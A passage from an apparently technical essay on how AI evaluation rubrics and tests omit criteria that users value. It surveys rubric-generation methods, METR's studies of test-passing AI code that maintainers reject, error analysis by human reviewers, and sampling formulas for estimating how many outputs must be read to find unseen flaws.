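| Human examples or comments | People record promises, or notice when a summary omits one | Yes, if each team supplies its own |
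| Failures seen while running | The system records what follows, such as a repeat call | Yes, if the consequences differ |

### Criteria from a model's own knowledge

The simplest method is to show a model the task and ask it for a rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such rubrics match human ones. It has 1,147 pairs of answers. Each pair has a human verdict on which answer is better and a human rubric, usually of four to six yes-or-no criteria. Two annotators, working separately, wrote criteria based on the user's request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only criteria that had consensus.

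They tested five ways of generating a rubric:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria that matched no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

The best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the human criteria, even though it starts with broad criteria that people chose.

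Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria "hallucinations", which seems too harsh. Some may be real requirements that the human rubrics lack, because Bond and colleagues found that people leave out about half of their own objectives, and the reviewer discarded criteria that lacked consensus. The recovery figures measure how much of the annotators' lists a method found, and those lists may omit some of what users wanted.

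Seven models judged the pairs. With rubrics they had generated themselves, they agreed with the human verdict 46.7 to 60.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Human rubrics raised agreement to between 73.4 and 85.3 per cent, a gain of 22 to 28 points for each model. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0 per cent with a full rubric of its own.

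The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult ones, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confidently worded.

Some of the failures occur even when the model has the knowledge to avoid them. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent over one that asked. A model that can do that calculation can also detect that the rate is missing, but it didn't include a criterion for this. Better prompting or a stronger model might fix such omissions without any new information about users.

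### Asking what a full score leaves out

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a more deliberate search of a model's knowledge. Their program, also called Rubricon, starts with sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate the two sets of answers. It then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit requirement of the task. Two probes look for what is still missing:

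1. In the *negative probe*, a model writes deliberately weak answers that the rubric may fail to penalise. A reviewing model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists the defects.
2. In the *completeness probe*, a model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion. A reviewing model, again without the rubric, lists what a high-quality answer would still need.

After each probe, another call to the model turns the relevant findings into new criteria, and a final step prunes misleading ones.

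The completeness probe tests directly for omissions. For a support call, the model would write a true summary in three bullets and under 100 words. The reviewer, which can see the call, might notice that the summary left out the Friday promise, whether or not the readers needed it.

To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues collected answers from eight models, ranked them by the generated rubric and by an expert's rubric, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order. These are the averages over four benchmarks in the first round:

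| Stage | Correlation with expert ranking | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from other drafts added | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Explicit requirements checked | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probe | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probe | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The negative probe raised the correlation by 0.026. The completeness probe raised it by only 0.007, which may be due to chance, but it came after the negative probe and so may have had fewer gaps left to find. A further round of additions and pruning raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method.

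Pruning could also remove a criterion that matters. Rubricon calculates an "edge" for each criterion:

edge = share of strong-model answers that pass − share of weak-model answers that pass

Rubricon deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. But suppose the strong model writes terse summaries and records the promise in one out of five, while the weak model writes rambling ones and records it in two out of three. The criterion for promises then has an edge of 0.20 − 0.67 = −0.47, so Rubricon deletes it.

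Rubricon's scores agreed with the human verdict on 59.8 per cent of the RubricBench pairs whose two scores clearly differed. Rubricon used GPT-5.1 to write the rubrics, so a newer model might do better. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the results.

### Comparing outputs during training

A method can also look for differences between outputs that the rubric ignores. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this while a model is training. At each step:

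1. The current model and a control model answer the same question several times. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
2. An extractor model compares eight pairs of answers, one from each source, with the existing rubric in view. It proposes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Its prompt tells it to base every criterion on one of the answers and not on its own knowledge.
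3. A further call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, each with a positive weight.
4. A grader scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the model trains on those scores.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with human rubrics and compared several ways of extending the rubrics. The first three rows below come from a model trained on general questions, and the last from one trained on expert questions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

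| Test | Original model | Human rubrics only | Criteria added from single answers | Criteria added by comparison with original | Criteria added by comparison with previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Score on human criteria, expert questions | 33.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |

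Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points over human rubrics alone, which matches the AlpacaEval results. Adjusting for length reduces the AlpacaEval gain to 2.4–3.5 points, so much of the unadjusted gain seems to come with longer answers. On human criteria for new questions, the gain is about 2 points, and criteria drawn from single answers did almost as well.

The most common themes among the new criteria were reproducibility and transparency, followed by practicality (8.3 per cent) and resistance to gaming the rubric (7.7 per cent). Others included clear organisation, causal reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. Someone might want these qualities in almost any technical answer.

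In one published example, a user with glyoxal in the lab asks for an economical way to make another chemical from it, and for any hazards. The human rubric has 20 criteria, and comparison with the original model added 13. At least five of the added criteria restate or refine human ones, such as using glyoxal as the starting material and identifying the hazards of each step. Others are new, including how to purify the product and how to scale up production. Purification could well be a real omission from the human rubric, since the user presumably wants a usable product. Scaling up is more doubtful, because the user mentioned only a lab. Both criteria were used in training, and no expert was asked about either.

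A proof in the same paper shows how much a missing criterion can mislead training. It compares the direction in which the true reward would push the model with the direction in which the rubric pushes it:

difference between the directions ≤ G × total weight of the unlisted criteria

Here G depends on how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Adding a criterion that users hold reduces the possible error. The proof assumes that users want everything in the rubric, so it doesn't cover the error from adding a criterion they don't want.

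Comparison also can't find a quality that every answer lacks, so the choice of control matters. If training gradually removed promises from support summaries, the original model's summaries would still contain them, and the extractor could notice the loss. Comparing with the previous step's version would reveal little, because it would be almost identical to the current one. The benchmark results favour neither control consistently, but they don't measure which is better at detecting a quality that training has gradually removed.

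### Expert writing as the standard

An extractor that finds a difference between two answers still has to guess which is better. Two methods avoid this guess by assuming that an expert's answer is better than a model's.

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, score each proposed criterion by how well it separates the two:

gap = expert answer's score − average score of the model's answers

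If the expert's summary records a promise but only one of four model summaries does, the gap for that criterion is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. SibylSense stores criteria by category in a memory bank, along with their average gaps. To guide the next rubric, it gives the generator the best criteria from each category. Once the gaps stop improving, it trains the model on the resulting rubrics. The trained model's answers satisfy the old criteria, so those gaps shrink, and the program searches for new criteria that still separate the model's answers from the expert's.

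The experiments used eight expert answers for each of two tasks, medical questions and summaries of US government reports. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting rubrics separated answers better than static rubrics did and led to better training results. But the experts' omissions carry over into the rubrics. If an expert's summary leaves out a promise, the criterion for promises can't have a positive gap.

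A criterion may also have no gap because the model has learned to meet it, even though it still matters. If the next rubric leaves it out, later training could undo the improvement. In one experiment, a model trained on one set of rubrics got worse on another, which shows that this risk is real.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, ran that experiment as part of a study of AI research agents. They removed one section from a published paper, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Model judges without a rubric preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons. With an ordinary generated rubric, the judges scored the model's version higher every time.

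The researchers then optimised the instructions for generating rubrics. In each round, a model was given the current instructions, the gap between the human and model scores, and the cases where the human text had scored too low. It rewrote the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The researchers used eight papers for the optimisation and five others to check the results.

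Between the early and later rubrics, the average score on the five papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human writing and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model writing. The early rubrics listed the claims and results a section should mention, which favoured sections that summarised the whole paper. The later ones rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. Selection is a new criterion, because a list of things to include gives no credit for leaving something out.

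A larger gap alone doesn't show that the rubrics measure quality, since any habit that distinguishes people from models would widen it. Two further tests support the researchers' interpretation:

- The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones.
- The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on the rubrics and compared its sections of their own papers with the original model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's version 16 times and the original's twice.

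The second test was small, and the judges had designed the method.

They repeated the process to find faults that remained after training. In the table, a score of 10 equals the human original:

| Model | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

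Training on the first set of rubrics lowered the model's score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. The optimiser had designed the second set to expose the trained model's faults, so a low score was likely. But the untrained model had scored higher on the same rubrics, which suggests that training damaged something the first set didn't cover. Adding the second set to training reversed the drop. The score on the third set, which wasn't used in training, also rose.

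Even so, the rubric scores did not reflect some changes. In a separate experiment on continuing stories, sentences averaged 17 words in the human originals, 13 in the model's text before training and 27 afterwards. When Li and colleagues added a small program that compared sentence length, punctuation and similar features with the human text, the model's average fell to 20. The rubric score was 8.2 with and without the program, so it did not reveal the difference, which they found by counting features directly.

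### Criteria from comments

Expert comments can supply information that a finished text doesn't, because they explain what is wrong. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, derive rubrics from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages:

1. A model reads the comments on a set of documents and drafts a rubric.
2. Another model receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric. It predicts the reviewer's comment and names the criteria it used.
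3. A judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment and explains the score.
4. A model revises the rubric, with each error linked to the criteria that produced it.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds and kept the rubric that worked best on separate validation documents.

On new documents, the model's average prediction score over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 3.97 with similar past comments instead of a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the refined version. Most of the rubric's benefit therefore came from the first reading of the comments.

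Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviews. On research proposals, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, and on essays it rose from 7.98 to 8.71. The average gain on these two tasks was about 0.6 points, compared with 2.4 on the other seven, where a model had written the comments from known criteria. Those synthetic comments probably express the criteria more consistently than real reviewers' comments do.

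Because the synthetic tasks have known criteria, they allow a more direct test. On six of them, a judge rated from 0 to 10 how well the learned rubrics covered the original criteria. Refinement raised the average coverage rating by 1.17 points but slightly lowered the rating for avoiding unnecessary criteria. In the proposal task, refinement expanded the rubric from five items to nine. Some additions were plainly new, such as criticising a literature review for listing papers without comparing them.

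The method can learn only from concerns that reviewers have expressed. The program could derive a general criterion for the follow-up team from several comments about missing promises, but not if no reviewer had noticed the omission. Yoshida and colleagues also tell the model which passage the reviewer marked, so their scores don't show whether it could find the problem on its own.

### Failures seen while running

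Some missing criteria become visible when an agent does a task badly but still passes the evaluation. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases to repair the evaluation program. In the main experiment, agents worked on 30 tasks involving files and folders. Experts had already written checking programs for these tasks, but VeriEvolve wrote its own from the instructions, without seeing the experts' versions.

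VeriEvolve first writes test cases, including near misses, and a program that classifies them correctly. Agents then improve their workflow against that program, which stays fixed during the search. With this method, a weaker agent, GLM-5.2, went from completing 6 tasks to completing 18, as judged by the experts' programs. VeriEvolve's programs accepted its results on 21 tasks, so they wrongly passed three.

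In one of those three, the agent had to reproduce a folder structure and put a placeholder in each empty folder. VeriEvolve's program checked only five of the eight empty folders, and GLM-5.2 had left out the other three. VeriEvolve compared this result with a correct one from Claude, found the missing folders, and created pairs of test cases with and without each fault. It revised its program to check all eight, and GLM-5.2 then completed the task. The other two repairs concerned exact text and a required code correction.

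These are clear examples of finding missing criteria, but they relied on an expert's program to detect that something was wrong. The researchers also considered dropping the program and treating every difference between the strong and weak agents' accepted results as suspicious. This would have flagged all three faulty results but also 10 of the 18 correct ones, so someone would still have had to separate the real faults from the harmless differences.

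VeriEvolve also discards any difference that the instructions don't support. This prevents it from requiring every detail of Claude's solution, but it means it recovers only requirements that the instructions state or imply. It can't check anything outside the data it observes. For three of 21 database tasks, it couldn't build an evaluator because the available data didn't adequately show whether the agent had succeeded.

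A support company could use failures in a similar way, but only if it kept later calls and linked them to the right summaries. If customers repeatedly rang about promises that employees didn't know of, the records would suggest that the summaries had left those promises out.

### A better score without a new quality

A higher benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a method found a missing quality. Splitting a known criterion into smaller ones can have the same effect. Take four invented support summaries, which an expert gives one point for each of three correct details and one for recording a promise:

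| Summary | Correct details | Promise recorded | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | 4 |
| B | 3 | No | 3 |
| C | 2 | No | 2 |
| D | 1 | No | 1 |

Three possible rubrics would score them as follows:

| Rubric | A | B | C | D | Correlation with expert's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All details correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| One criterion for each detail | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
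| All details correct, promise recorded | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The second rubric distinguishes C from D, while the third distinguishes A from B. Both raise the correlation by the same amount, but only the third fills the gap. Rubricon's rise from 0.359 to 0.428 could reflect either kind of improvement. So could its training result, in which a model trained with its rubrics scored 4.5 per cent higher on physicians' criteria than one trained with the best rival's. The win rates that Rezaei and colleagues report are ambiguous in the same way, and changes in length make them even harder to interpret.

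Counting the criteria a method recovers is more informative. RubricBench checks them against human lists, and Feedback-to-Rubrics checks them against criteria known to be in the comments. VeriEvolve identifies the exact constraints it repaired. A stricter test would delete important criteria from an expert's rubric, optimise against the rest, and then count how many of the deleted criteria a method restored and how many unwanted ones it added. The test should include requirements that only one group of users has, because a model can't infer those from general knowledge.

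### Qualities that nothing expresses

None of these methods can establish that users care about a quality if neither the model nor the data contains any sign of it. Suppose some customers find the company's follow-up calls intrusive and switch to another company without complaining. The employees don't notice, and the system records only people who call again. The problem won't show up in comparisons of summaries, the supervisor's comments or the record of repeat calls.

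A model may still guess that some customers leave for this reason, because its training data describes other businesses where that happened. The guess could be right, but the company would need new evidence to check it, such as interviews with customers who left. A program could suggest and conduct the interviews, but the customers would have to provide the answers.

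## Evidence on human review, and how much is needed

When the data contain no sign of a missing criterion, someone who knows the users has to look for it. Much of the evidence on what they find comes from open-source software, where an experienced developer, called a *maintainer*, reads each proposed change and decides whether to accept it. Automatic tests can score the same change, so researchers can compare the maintainer's decision with the test results.

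### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has made this comparison twice. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects. Human developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to use. They found these faults:

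| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed them (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor quality, such as code that is hard to read | 50% | 64% |

The developers' tests check only whether the code works, so the first row shows mis-measurement in one of the four passing attempts. The other rows cover qualities the tests omit. Passing attempts had these faults about as often as failing ones, so passing seems to be little evidence that an attempt is free of them, although four attempts are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt usable. Both projects have strict standards, and a less demanding one might have accepted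 some of the code.

In a larger study in March 2026, METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect personal judgement. METR adjusted for this by dividing acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rate for AI changes that had passed the tests was about 50 per cent. Across all the tasks, the models' success rates based on the maintainers' verdicts were 24 percentage points lower than those based on the tests.

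The adjustment is rough because it rests on only 47 human changes. The margin of error around 68 per cent runs from about 55 to 81, so a raw rate of 34 per cent could become anything from 42 to 62 after adjustment. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. But the gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers being fussy about final details, because METR got very similar results when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable.

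The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes were poor in quality, for instance wordy or inconsistent with the project's standards, which is an omitted quality because the tests don't check it. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and others failed to fix the issue. The tests do try to detect these last two faults, so those cases are mostly mis-measurement. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, so omission explains only part of the gap.

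METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers revise their work in response to a maintainer's comments. The maintainers' reviews revealed that the instructions and tests left out the project's standards. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults, but someone would first have had to notice the omission.

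People also found more gaps than agents did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. Agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five software engineers also reviewed each one. The agents and researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249.

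The two groups differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common label on 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. The engineers may have been stricter without being more accurate. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

### Human direction in a running loop

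People can also redirect a loop while it is running. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues tested this with an agent that builds benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds. In each round, AI models attempted the tasks, and a model judge checked the benchmark against five criteria, including correctness and usefulness. Among the versions that met all five criteria, the loop kept the one on which the models scored lowest, because researchers learn little from a benchmark that every model can solve.

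The researchers varied how much direction the agent received. It worked alone in one run. In others, a person told it in one sentence what to test, or wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. The directed runs in this table produced a benchmark on whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark:

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
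|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer supplied the scores that guided the loop, but the benchmark was also hard for the other two models, whose scores the loop didn't use. The effect was smaller on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed. There, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 after one sentence of direction and 84.4 after detailed direction.

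In another run, the agent stopped making progress after five rounds, so Li and colleagues split the run in two at the sixth. In one branch, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade solutions by how the repaired code behaved. The other branch continued without help. The best version scored 64.2 with guidance and 88.1 without it on Muse Spark, 54.2 and 85.6 on Muse Glimmer, and 48.8 and 83.8 on Nemotron.

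These results rest on very few runs. Only one run had no direction, and its agent chose its own topic, so the table mixes the effect of direction with the effect of the topic. The split run is a fairer comparison because both branches had the same first five rounds, but there is only one such pair. Each score averages only ten tasks.

The experiment also didn't quite test whether people can find missing criteria, because the loop was already optimising the benchmark for difficulty and people mainly showed it how to achieve that. The judge's criteria did more to cover qualities that the scores left out. In the run without direction, each of the first three versions scored 100 on Muse Spark, but one failed all five criteria and another failed two. In one benchmark, the judge found that files given to the solvers contained the answers, while the scores alone would have suggested only that the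 benchmark was easy.

### Error analysis

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to evaluate AI systems, recommend reading outputs before automating anything. In *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?* (2025), they write that an optimiser can refine a prompt to deal with known failures, "but it cannot discover new ones". This agrees with the argument about the two companies, although a model that rewrites prompts may guess at an unlisted failure, and a person may notice one by reading the prompt it produces. Husain and Shankar also cite criteria drift as a reason not to set a metric once and hand it to an optimiser.

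They call their method *error analysis*. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out steps that amount to the following:

1. Collect a varied sample of *traces*, which are complete records of users' sessions with the system.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read the traces and write a free-form note on anything that seems wrong. At first, it is enough to note the first failure in each trace, because later ones may follow from it.
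3. Group similar notes into types of failure, and count each type.
4. Keep reading until new traces stop revealing new types or changing the existing ones.

The free-form notes help find omissions. A support supervisor filling in a form that covers only accuracy, brevity and format might never mention that a summary leaves out promises. Given a blank space and the question "What is wrong with this summary?", the same supervisor could write "the next person won't know about Friday".

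In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reviewing at least 100 traces. A person should annotate the first 30 alone, because an agent's early suggestions may bias their judgement. The agent can then look for similar failures in the remaining traces, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Models can also help group the notes, but their categories may hide an important distinction. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining of "lag". A model might file their complaints under "performance issues", and the team would then overlook a recurring problem with slow responses.

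The agent's help also affects the decision to stop reviewing. If it looks for traces that resemble known failures, the person will mostly see known failures, so finding no new ones will be weak evidence that none remain. A team can avoid this by also reviewing some randomly chosen traces and basing the decision on those.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose a flaw affects a share p of outputs, and a reviewer who meets it recognises it with probability r. If the reviewer reads n randomly chosen outputs, and each output gives an independent chance of recognition, then:

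probability of finding the flaw at least once = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

For a flaw in 2 per cent of outputs, a reviewer who always recognises it has an 87 per cent chance of finding it in 100 outputs. If the reviewer recognises it only half the time, the chance falls to 63 per cent. Here are some other cases:

| Outputs with the flaw | How often the reviewer recognises it | Chance of finding it in 30 outputs | Chance of finding it in 100 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
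|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always | 96% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 10% | Half the time | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | Always | 45% | 87% | 149 |
| 2% | Half the time | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.5% | Always | 14% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.5% | Half the time | 7% | 22% | 1,197 |

Thirty outputs are therefore enough to find common flaws but not rare ones. If a review of 100 random outputs finds no flaws, it rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only recognisable flaws that affect more than about 3 per cent of outputs.

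Whether a flaw is recognised often depends on the reviewer, but the formula treats it as random for each output. Suppose half of all possible reviewers know that promises matter and always notice when one is missing, while the other half never notice. If promises are missing from 2 per cent of summaries, one reviewer who reads 100 summaries has a 43 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Reading more summaries can't raise that chance above 50 per cent, because half of reviewers would never notice. If two reviewers read 50 different summaries each, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 53 per cent, and with four reading 25 each it is 59 per cent. So it can be better to divide the same amount of reading among several people, particularly if they do different jobs.

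Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used the same kind of formula for tests of computer interfaces. In some of the studies they analysed, researchers watched people use a system, and in others, evaluators inspected it. If the system has N problems, and one person's session reveals the average problem with probability λ, then:

problems found after i people = N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

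The average λ was 0.31, so five people would find about 84 per cent of the problems. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and five people would find 47 per cent of the problems at the lowest value and 99 per cent at the highest. These figures don't carry over directly to AI outputs, because a test user works through a whole interface, while a reviewer who reads one summary sees only a few of the summariser's faults.

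The same data show how much expertise matters. Three groups inspected a telephone banking system. On average, an evaluator with no special training found 22 per cent of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41 per cent, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface found 60 per cent.

Nielsen and Landauer also cite a finding that evaluators had much more trouble noticing missing features in paper designs than in working prototypes. This suggests that a support supervisor might find more omissions in the summaries by using them to handle follow-up calls than by only reading them.

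### Estimating what remains unseen

Reviewers don't know in advance how common the undiscovered flaws are, but the flaws they have found only once provide a clue. If many types have appeared exactly once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate:

chance that the next output shows a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of outputs reviewed

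Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 support summaries and notes the first flaw in each. Seventy have no flaw. The other 30 contain eight types of flaw, which appear 12, 8, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three types appeared only once, so the next summary has about a 3 per cent chance of showing a new type. At that rate, the supervisor would have to review an average of 33 more summaries to find each new type, and the team can decide whether that is worth the time.

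Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this method to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find faults in software. It also describes a formula from ecology, Chao1, which gives a lower estimate of the total number of types. If S is the number found so far, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the total is at least about:

S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

For the supervisor's review, this gives 8 + 9/4, or about 10, which suggests that at least two types remain undiscovered.

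With only 100 outputs, these estimates are rough. *STADS* cites a proof that the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n for n outputs, which allows a typical error of up to 10 percentage points for 100 outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a stricter guarantee, but at 95 per cent confidence it allows an error of about 52 points for 100 outputs, which is too large to be useful. For 10,000 outputs, it allows about 5 points.

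The estimates also assume that the chance of each type stays the same during the review. *STADS* gives an example where this assumption failed. After ten minutes, a fuzzer had run 70.5 per cent of a program's statements, and the formula predicted that it would reach 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes. It actually reached 83.3 per cent, because it had used its earlier discoveries to choose new inputs. An optimiser that rewrites a prompt partway through a review would cause the same kind of error.

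The estimates also don't cover flaws that the reviewer can't recognise. *STADS* compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If the supervisor doesn't know that promises matter, they won't count a missing promise, even as a type seen once. The estimate could then fall to zero even though most summaries leave promises out.

### Why each round needs fresh outputs

A review describes one version of a system, and an optimiser can change many outputs with little effect on the total score. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found this in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* when they optimised prompts on five benchmarks and tracked individual answers. On 49 legal questions, seven wrong answers became right and six right answers became wrong under one optimised prompt, a net gain of one. In five of nine comparisons, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong was at least five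 times the net change.

The flaws can therefore change after each round, and may become easier to find. In the support-call example, the Original prompt leaves out promises in 10 per cent of summaries and the No-future prompt in 95 per cent. A supervisor who reads ten summaries from each prompt, and always notices a missing promise, has a 65 per cent chance of finding one with the Original prompt and is practically certain to find one with the No-future prompt. A review done only before optimisation could miss a problem that is obvious afterwards.

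The new outputs should also come from new inputs, because an optimiser can partly fit a prompt to the questions used to choose it. In the 17 runs where Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on those questions, but by only 5.2 on unseen ones.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar problem in a search for prompts to check AI-written clinical notes. An improvement of five to seven points on 20 consultations did not appear on 47 others.

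Choosing the best of several candidates can produce such a gain by chance. Suppose ten prompts each meet a criterion 80 per cent of the time, and a team tests each on 20 calls. If the results are independent, the highest score will average about 93 per cent, although no prompt is better than the others. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) identifies this as adaptive overfitting, a classic problem in which repeated tests on one small set inflate the best score.

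A reviewer who read the same 100 calls after every round would also see a sample that looked better than calls in general, because the optimiser would already have dealt with the flaws the reviewer reported. Wang's advice about the robot's test scenes, to keep some old cases and add new ones every round, therefore applies to reviews too.

If it takes ten minutes to compare a summary with its recording, reviewing 149 summaries takes about 25 hours, and reviewing them afresh after each of ten rounds takes about 250. Nielsen and Landauer recommend evaluating early versions less thoroughly, because every redesign can introduce new problems. In their example of a medium-large project, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest with about three test users or four evaluators per version. If each new version cost $20,000 to make, it was highest with about seven test users or eight evaluators.

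A support team could similarly review 20 fresh summaries per round. If a recognisable flaw affected 2 per cent of summaries throughout, the team would have a 98 per cent chance of finding it within ten rounds. If the flaw first appeared in the last round, the chance would be only 33 per cent, so the team should review a larger sample before releasing the final version. The theorem on review intervals implies that the team should also review more often if the optimiser makes larger changes.

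### Different answers with similar scores

Reviewers may find more if they see several versions instead of only the one with the highest score. Planners developed this idea for decisions about land and water. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that mathematical models of these decisions leave out important considerations, so the plan that scores best on the model's objectives may not be the best one. The best plan may even be in the model's "inferior region", meaning that another plan does better on some of the model's objectives and no worse on the rest. Brill suggested using optimisation to generate alternatives for people to examine.

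Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, describe a method for doing this called Hop, Skip and Jump. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Find the plan that scores best on the listed objectives.
2. Set a target slightly below that score.
3. Among the plans that meet the target, find one that differs as much as possible from those already found.
4. Repeat step 3 to produce a small set of alternatives.

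A test of the method on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission produced plans that scored well on the listed objectives but used the land in very different ways. In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) applied the method to the location of sewage works and pipes, allowing costs 5 or 10 per cent above the minimum.

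In the support summariser example, comparing outputs from prompts with similar scores could reveal a missing criterion. The No-future and Quoting prompts score almost the same (0.94 and 0.936), but their summaries are worth 0.69 and 0.95 to the follow-up team, because only Quoting records most of the promises. A supervisor who saw only summaries from No-future, the higher-scoring prompt, might not think of promises, but would be much more likely to notice them if both prompts' summaries of the same call were side by side.

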